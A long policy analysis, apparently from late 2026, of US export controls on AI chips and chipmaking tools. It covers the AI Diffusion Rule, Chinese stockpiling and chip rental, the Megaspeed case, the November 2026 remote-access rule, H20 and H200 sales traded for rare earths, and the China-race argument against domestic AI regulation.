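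The case for issuing the rule in January 2025 is that the next administration might not have acted. Later events partly support this argument. The Trump administration withdrew its only known draft of a worldwide replacement, and it didn't restrict Chinese firms' remote access until its 22nd month in office.

But they could not make their successors enforce the rule, and the four months before the compliance date gave the new administration time to drop it before any exporter had applied for a license under it or any country had reached its quota. Ten months of consultation had delayed the release. An earlier release would have produced some evidence about whether the quotas worked, and perhaps given companies that had already qualified as trusted buyers a reason to want the system kept.

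The rush achieved something, since two parts of the rule survived the rescission. But it also did some damage, because officials moved the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries into a new worldwide system, which made a control that already worked depend on one their successors were likely to reject. They could have left the 2023 text in place and added the quotas separately. The same sale would then have faced two license requirements, but their successors could have repealed the quotas without casting doubt on the older requirement.

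### What a temporary measure would have prevented

The smallest fix would have been to add a sentence to the May 2025 press release confirming that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a license. That would have removed most of the doubt about subsidiaries without delaying the relief for allies.

Commerce could also have suspended the rule formally, as it did later in 2025 with the rule on affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued both that suspension and its extension as regulations with an end date. A similar regulation for the Diffusion Rule could have stated which version of each provision applied in the meantime. Exporters would then have had a legal text to rely on and less reason to fear prosecution years later.

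GAO's decision describes a 2023 case in which the Education Department gave student borrowers 12 months without reporting missed payments or sending debts to collectors. Borrowers still owed the money, and interest still accrued. GAO had found that the department did not need to submit this pause to Congress because it changed only when penalties would apply. Commerce might have similarly postponed the compliance date for the quotas, although GAO would not necessarily have treated that delay the same way.

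If the administration had only suspended the rule, a company planning a data center in Warsaw would have had to allow for the quotas coming back, and some projects might have gone elsewhere. The administration wanted to reassure such investors, and a promise to abolish the rule was more reassuring than a year's suspension for review.

A deadline would not have guaranteed a replacement either. A one-year suspension from May 2025 would have expired two months after Commerce withdrew its draft. Officials would then have had to extend the suspension, write another rule or let the quotas take effect. They would probably have extended it, as they did with the one-year suspension of the affiliates rule.

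A suspension also would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, unless officials had kept some of the Diffusion Rule's limits for the countries where those companies rented most. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were in the middle tier. Commerce could have exempted Poland and kept a license requirement for these four while it worked on a replacement. In November 2026, it imposed a license requirement on all four and on Brazil.

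## Controls that came late: stockpiling, redesigned chips and rented computing

Haste caused much of the trouble with the AI Diffusion Rule, but several other chip controls lost some of their effect because they came late. While U.S. officials deliberated, Chinese companies bought the machines and memory they expected to lose access to. They also bought chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the law, and rented computing power in other countries. Most of this was legal at the time, so they could do it openly and on a large scale.

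### Buying before the deadline

China imported $4.3 billion worth of chipmaking tools in October 2023, nearly 80% more than a year earlier. Its chipmakers had good reason to buy before controls tightened further. Japanese controls on these tools had taken effect in July and Dutch ones in September, though the Dutch toolmaker ASML could still ship some restricted lithography machines until the end of the year. In mid-October, Washington announced tighter limits of its own, to take effect a month later. The 80% figure probably overstates the rush, because the first American controls had just disrupted the trade in October 2022, the month used for comparison.

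The buying continued into 2024, with imports of $25.9 billion in the first seven months, or about $3.7 billion a month. Some of this was ordinary investment in factories for older kinds of chips, which use tools that the United States mostly doesn't restrict, and the totals don't separate it from stockpiling. But the Dutch toolmakers' remark that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their orders suggests that firms were buying machines faster than they could use them.

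Stockpiled tools last much longer than the chips in the earlier stock equation. A lithography machine can run for decades if someone supplies parts and repairs it. Limits on maintenance, such as those in the MATCH Act, could therefore make up for some of the delay in imposing controls.

Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had months of warning before the U.S. restricted it. Reuters reported in early August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese firms were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected U.S. export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued those controls in December. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks of HBM, so the stockpile of about 13 million stacks was enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate.

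Officials might have stopped part of this buying if they had issued the memory limits separately. The controls on tools involved Japan and the Netherlands, but the memory limits mainly affected two South Korean companies. But Washington would then have had to ask South Korea to accept lost sales at short notice.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the October 2022 rule. The chip had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its connection to other chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, which was enough to avoid the license requirement. The H800, a slowed version of the H100, followed in the spring of 2023.

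| Chip | TPP | Connection, gigabytes per second | License needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Officials dropped the connection test on October 17, 2023. They first gave companies 30 days to comply, but on October 23 they told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its chips immediately, which left little time for a last rush of deliveries.

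By then Nvidia had been selling the A800 for about a year and the H800 for about half a year. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The chips due in 2023 have the combined processing power of about 32,000 H100s, and the update should have stopped the 2024 deliveries.

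H800 chips stayed useful long after their sales ended. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, describes training on a cluster of 2,048 of them. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to move data between chips. They would have needed to reserve some units on any chip, so the slower connection used up less than 15% of each chip's units. This was a nuisance for a skilled team but didn't stop the training.

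In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but very fast memory, so it was good at running trained models. SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia was on course to deliver more than a million H20s that year. Commerce restricted the chip in April 2025, 18 months after the October 2023 update to the controls.

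These delays probably happened because it is hard to set limits that cover redesigned chips without also catching products that nobody meant to restrict. Even after a year's work, the 2023 update caught a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Still, officials would have known about the A800, since Nvidia announced it publicly. They could have restricted it by letter in 2022, as they had restricted the A100 that August, and revised the general limits later.

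### Four years of renting

Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips abroad for 49 months after the October 2022 rule, because the first chip rules did not change an older U.S. position on cloud computing. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was outside its regulations, and repeated this in 2014.

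Officials knew about the gap by October 2023, when they asked the public how to deal with this kind of renting. The House passed its first bill on the subject in September 2024, and the Diffusion Rule's quotas would have limited how many chips were available to rent in Southeast Asia. In January 2026, officials included a safeguard in the rule that opened the way for H200 sales. As published in the Federal Register, the safeguard requires buyers to screen their own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. It covers only H200s and similar chips sold to China, not more powerful chips in other countries.

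The administration was preparing a broader rule before the scandal at Nvidia broke. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Much of their criticism concerned a company called Megaspeed.

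### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a data center firm based in Singapore, was once a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Commerce began its 2024 investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade. During the June 2025 inspection, officials interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive, who the company says left two months later. The Justice Department had asked Commerce to hand over the criminal case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). As of November 10, 2026, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

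Two days later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that he had admitted to several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23. After hearing from senior US officials, the board was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board's chair had ruled out a return only the previous Wednesday.

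Hours after the reinstatement, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that officials based the listing on a risk and did not claim proof that any chips were diverted. The table separates what officials have established from what they or the press only suspect.

| Statement | Standing in late November 2026 |
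|---|---|
| Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Confirmed by the Commerce and Justice Departments |
| Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of involvement in chip diversion | Finding of the committee that controls the Entity List |
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Suspicion; the company denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny found no report of charges |
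| Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies | Suspicion; renting was generally legal at the time |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Suspicion; The New York Times reported contact with China's main spy agency |
| Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia | Press reports |

The suspected smuggling of chips into China would have been a crime, and better enforcement might have stopped it earlier. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold remote access. That would have used a gap that officials had left open, so only a new rule could stop it.

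"Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the resignation. But the committee can add a company by majority vote, so if enough departments wanted Megaspeed listed, it is unclear why they didn't vote to add it. Officials may also have wanted to protect the criminal case, though secrecy mattered less once agents had interviewed the company's chief executive.

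The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it probably did little to reduce Nvidia's direct sales to the company, but it may still affect other suppliers. Megaspeed now needs a license for all goods covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that they should refuse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covers AI chips, because it lacks a footnote that officials often use to include goods made abroad. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover AI chips made abroad. That seems right, since the November rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. McGuire's objection may be stronger for other foreign-made goods.

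Commerce also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba said it would use all legal avenues to protect its reputation and that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Megaspeed is only part of the suspected traffic. SemiAnalysis estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China, counting all routes. That is roughly a million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. No court or government agency has confirmed the estimate.

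### What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Its main part requires an exporter to get a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based there. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Officials will judge applications case by case.

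The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips involved, and the count can cover several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers" are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. For example, an operator near Kuala Lumpur might give a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the rule applies.

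If a data center starts supplying that much computing to Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner or whoever transfers the chips needs a license then. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it has no exemption for products with only a small share of American content. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see.

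The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, although they still need a license to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

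Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they miss the deadline, they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is more serious for an operator that plans to expand than for one that already has the chips it wants.

The public can comment until January 19, two months after the rule took effect, which leaves BIS 29 days to make changes before the 90-day deadline. Operators can't safely wait for those changes, because BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023. At that pace, an application would have to arrive by January 10 to get an answer in time.

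### The limit in chips

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which puts the limit at roughly 760 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The limit is much lower for newer chips. The last row uses the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States in January 2026, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found had 3.54 times the TPP of an H200.

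| Chip | TPP | Number needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| Most powerful Nvidia chip in January 2026 | About 56,000 | About 215 |

A cluster of 760 H100s is small for frontier AI. The largest American clusters of late 2024 had about 130 times as many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips rated at 15,800 TPP each, or 32 million TPP in total, so its cluster would have needed a license under this rule. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which a company with 760 equivalent chips could complete in about five months. The limit would therefore slow a project like V3 but not prevent it. It is a much greater obstacle to the far larger training runs of 2026.

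A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers would stay under the limit at each one and have 7,000 chips in total, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used. The customer would have to network the chips to train one model on all of them, and networking them might make them "linked" under the rule, but each operator might know only about its own 700. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the method of adding up capacity key issues for public comment.

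### The costs of a late rule released quickly

The rule appeared four days after Huang resigned, in the same week as President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department as "rushing" to put it in place. That word fits the release better than the drafting, since the document runs to 132 pages and officials had apparently been working on it for months.

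BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote this rule, which is unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury and the NSC may have stepped in because they thought Commerce was moving too slowly, which would fit Bessent's complaint about Megaspeed. But BIS still has to answer companies' questions and decide on their license applications. If its staff had little part in the drafting, they may not know what the drafters meant by a disputed phrase.

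Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The government could reply that those opinions covered the sale of computing services, while exporters have needed a license since 2023 to send chips abroad for Chinese-headquartered companies. The government has five years to bring a case, so a company that followed BIS's published advice in 2024 could now worry about sales it thought were legal.

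The early disruption went beyond Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis reported that server orders and data center loans were on hold, though some are probably only delayed, since exporters can apply for licenses. But the license requirement for the five countries also applies to local customers, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese clients may have to wait too.

A rule in 2023 would have cost these businesses less, because few operators would have already bought expensive chips, borrowed money or signed long contracts with Chinese customers in mind. Many had done so by late 2026. The delay gave Chinese companies more computing and increased the losses to everyone else when the rule finally came.

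The public saw the rule three days before it took effect. This short notice had one clear benefit, because it left exporters almost no time to rush chips to the five countries. Customers can't stockpile rented computing as they can chips or memory, but they can hurry to finish their work. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took less than two months on 2,048 chips, so a Chinese developer with a similar cluster could complete a run of that size within the 90 days.

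EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule if Washington acted alone. Supporters of the rule thought it was overdue. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said China had been using such loopholes "for years".

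### The case for having waited

One good reason not to act in 2022 was that a sudden rule could have damaged cooperation with the countries where the data centers are, before that cooperation had produced anything. Washington needs their help because American agents can't search a building in Singapore on their own. Singapore's police took part in the 2025 inspection of Megaspeed. After the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a conduit".

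But the final rule was not very diplomatic. Officials released it with three days' notice and warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. If the administration waited so that it could win these governments over before issuing the rule, the delay doesn't seem to have achieved much.

Renting was also legal. It brought revenue to American chip sellers and cloud companies, and because the chips stayed outside China, Washington could later cut off access to them. Many customers had no connection with frontier AI or the military. The exemption for recommendation systems reflects this, and a hurried rule in 2022 might have left that exemption out.

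The strongest reason to wait was that officials in 2022 couldn't have known how much computing Chinese developers would rent or how useful it would be to them. Waiting did little harm at first, because the market was small. If Chinese renting doubled every year after the October 2022 rule, for example, it would go from 1 unit in the first year to 2, 4 and 8 in the next three, for a total of 15 units.

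| If the rule had come after | Renting it would have come too late to stop | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 unit | 7% |
| Two years | 3 units | 20% |
| Three years | 7 units | 47% |
| Four years | 15 units | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but any fast-growing market would show the same pattern. Waiting two years would have lost a fifth of the total, and the fourth year alone would have lost more than half. The case for waiting was therefore fairly good until about the end of 2024 and much weaker after that. By then officials had asked for public comment and the House had passed a bill.

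They could also have limited the growth without disrupting existing business. A rule in late 2024 could have let data centers keep their existing Chinese customers but required a license to add chips for them. In the example, if renting had stayed at its second-year level of 2 units, the four-year total would have been 7 units instead of 15.

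## Chip sales as bargaining material with Beijing

Officials who want to slow Chinese AI have to plan well ahead, because a chip control usually takes a year or more to affect Chinese models. Trade negotiators' timetable depends instead on summits, truce deadlines and supplies of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's supply. Since 2025, the Trump administration has repeatedly traded away chip controls before they had time to show much effect.

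### The H20, stopped and released within three months

The Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. The same month, the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other above 100%, and China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. After talks in London in June, China agreed to resume licensing magnets, and in July the administration told Nvidia it could sell the H20 again.

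Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put Nvidia's H20 chip into the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had also lobbied the president, so the magnets may not have been the only reason for allowing the sales.

In August, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

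The H20 brought in little revenue to share. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down, citing American proposals to track exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had such functions, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

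### What the January 2026 rule allowed

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. He had met Xi Jinping in South Korea less than six weeks earlier. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also credits months of lobbying by Huang for the decision.

The administration described the decision as good for security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The January rule introduced case-by-case review and capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half its shipments to American customers.

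The government's share rose to 25%, and officials found a legally safer way to collect it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the arrangement routed the chips through the United States so that the government could charge a 25% tariff when they arrived. An import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes, but the chips remain just as useful to a Chinese laboratory or army.

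*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimates that the cap might allow 787,000 to one million H200s, based on Nvidia's past U.S. sales. That range is a legal maximum, not a forecast, and it depends on how many years of past sales officials count. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If officials counted only new sales at the late-2025 pace, the cap would be at most 46,000 chips a year (23,000 × 4 ÷ 2).

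The estimate also assumes that officials grant the licenses and that Chinese companies can take delivery. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, so demand was not the problem.

Exporters also have to certify that their shipments won't delay American orders, which might have limited sales further. IFP doubted that Nvidia could honestly do so for newly made chips. The H200 uses the same memory stacks as the newer B200, so making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gained (0.75 × 2.3). IFP found much weaker evidence of harm from selling the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

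### Licensed in Washington, held up in Beijing

By May 2026, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then became the main obstacle. The Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In mid-July, a US trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped.

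The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each. Their American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of those chips in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. In April, Huang had called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

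| H200 chips | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies | More than 2 million | January 2026 | IFP |
| Maximum under the American cap | 787,000 to 1 million | March 2026 | IFP |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 | November 2026 | AsiaOne |

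The latest total for deliveries is an estimate. Kress said Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending October 25. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that is about 89,000 chips. That roughly matches the reported deliveries, since ten companies with 10,000 chips each would have 100,000. But some of the chips Nvidia sold may be among those in Hong Kong, and small numbers reached the mainland through intermediaries.

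China received roughly a tenth of the chips that IFP thought the rule might allow. The chips it received add about 3% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese firms. The 25% charge would have raised at most about $600 million.

The stored chips could matter much more, because Chinese compute would rise by about a fifth if Beijing let all 600,000 into the mainland. American chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the existing licenses cover these chips, Beijing could release them without a new decision in Washington.

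### Subsidiaries for rare earths

The administration also bargained over restrictions it had just imposed. At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which listed firms own at least 50%.

On October 9, China announced a much wider set of controls of its own. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices covering certain rare earths, battery materials and very hard industrial materials, along with related technology. Some also apply to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Washington claims similar power over foreign chips under its foreign direct product rule. Beijing had probably prepared the notices in advance, since drafting all six in ten days would have been hard.

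Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After talks in Kuala Lumpur and Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea, both governments suspended their new controls for a year, starting in November. China's April licensing requirements for seven rare earths stayed in force.

The exchange returned both countries to roughly where they had been in early September. It spared American manufacturers a severe shortage, but it also let listed Chinese firms buy through subsidiaries again, which the affiliates rule had blocked. Those firms now had time to stockpile or to reduce their stakes below 50%. Beijing also learned that it could get a new American control suspended within six weeks.

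In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the Biden administration kept its memory limits. Trump may be more willing to bargain than Biden was, but rare earth magnets are also harder to replace than those minerals, so Beijing had a stronger threat in 2025.

### The truce after its first year

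The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. When Trump hosted Xi in Washington that September, the two sides extended the truce by two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes the extension as postponing the main disputes, including those over technology restrictions and rare earths. US officials complained that China was delivering fewer rare earths than it had promised.

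Each government then renewed its side of the exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule again, until January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its waivers for critical minerals to the same date. Beijing also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended, but did not suspend a separate 10% tariff.

Chinese commentators presented the renewals as proof that Beijing keeps its promises. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. China's own October notices had also served as bargaining leverage.

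A two-month extension is too short for anyone to learn much about the affiliates rule's effect on Chinese AI. It also makes planning difficult for exporters, who don't know whether they will have to check every Chinese customer's ownership starting in mid-January. By then the rule will have been in force for about six weeks and suspended for 14 months.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting with no settlement on AI chips. Earlier summits had produced new trade and investment bodies and a framework for cutting tariffs. An analyst quoted in the article thought farm trade would be easier to advance than chips. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo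 Finance, 2026) also reports no breakthrough on chip controls or rare earths.

The two leaders had more to announce on AI safety. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

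Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than the agreement President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. An officer who spends a few seconds approving an AI's list of targets is involved in the decision, and outsiders could hardly check that even this brief review took place.

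Washington had released its rule on remote access to chips three days before the meeting. Trump had suggested that Lutnick held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport after this rule came out. Fear of Beijing's reaction may therefore have delayed some controls unnecessarily. It is too early to be sure, because China has threatened countermeasures and the truce expires on January 10. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until January 19, so negotiators could still offer to soften it.

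### Do sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argue that it is safer to sell China good chips than to leave the market to Huawei. Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would earn less money to fund its research, and Washington could still threaten to cut off the supply.

Chinese companies behave as if they want to stay with Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s had an unofficial price in mainland China of more than 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000, triple the price a year earlier. Eight licensed chips would cost about $216,000 without the rest of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

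But the companies don't have the final say. Chinese officials reportedly told them they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors for inference. Inference may account for up to two-thirds of the world's AI compute this year, according to a forecast cited by IFP. Beijing is therefore trying to reserve the larger part of the market for Chinese chips and allowing Nvidia's mainly for training, where Chinese chips are still weak.

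This weakens the case for sales. China's remaining dependence on American chips is in training, so the chips Beijing lets in are the ones most likely to help Chinese laboratories catch up with American models. Sales also take little business from Huawei while it can sell every chip it makes. In December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks conceded that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

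Supporters of sales can reply that the United States caused the problem. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, and the fall followed years of tightening controls. The dependence argument may have been much stronger in 2022, when Huawei had less to offer and Beijing had less reason to distrust American suppliers. It could also regain some strength if Beijing lets in the three million RTX cards, which companies could use for inference.

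Using chip sales as a bargaining tool makes it harder to restore China's dependence on American chips. A Chinese company will build its products around those chips only if it expects to be able to buy more of them. Since April 2025, Washington has stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, approved H200 sales and restricted access to rented chips, and Nvidia has halted H200 shipments without explanation. Threatening to cut off supply gives Washington leverage only while Chinese buyers still rely on American chips, and each new threat gives them another reason to stop relying on them.

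### Was it ever about security?

Critics of the deals argue that if the H20 was dangerous in April, it was still dangerous in July, and a 15% payment didn't make it safer. They conclude that an administration that sells exemptions must never have believed its own security argument.

However, governments do trade one security interest for another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited weapons that each considered vital. American arms makers need rare earths too, so officials could sincerely believe that the H20 was somewhat dangerous and that a shortage of rare-earth magnets was worse.

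A trade is weaker evidence against a security motive if officials who cared about security would often have made it too. Suppose an observer initially thinks a control is equally likely to be motivated by security or leverage. Assume that officials who only wanted leverage would trade the control away 90% of the time, and officials who wanted security would do so 20% of the time. After seeing the trade, the observer should put the chance of a security motive at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If the shortage was so serious that even security-minded officials would have made the trade 60% of the time, the chance is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%.

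The evidence also differs by control. The administration traded away the H20 restriction within three months, and Bessent's remark makes it plausible that leverage was a motive from the start. But the limits on Nvidia's best chips have stayed in place through every round of talks since 2022, and officials issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, an inconvenient time for the negotiators. The payments are the hardest part to defend as security policy, because they give the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

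Even if the critics are wrong about the motive, other governments may believe them. Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking tools for common security. Dutch and Japanese companies will find that harder to accept if the United States lifts its own controls in return for magnets and a share of the revenue.

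## The race as a reason to hurry or delay safety rules at home

In July 2025 the Trump administration cleared Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China. The same month, it cited the race with China as a reason to remove AI regulations at home. Opponents of regulation have made that argument since at least 2018. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recently argued that a lead over China would let American companies slow down and work on safety.

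### The argument since 2018

Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of the argument that regulation would help China in April 2018, when senators questioned him about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

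In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

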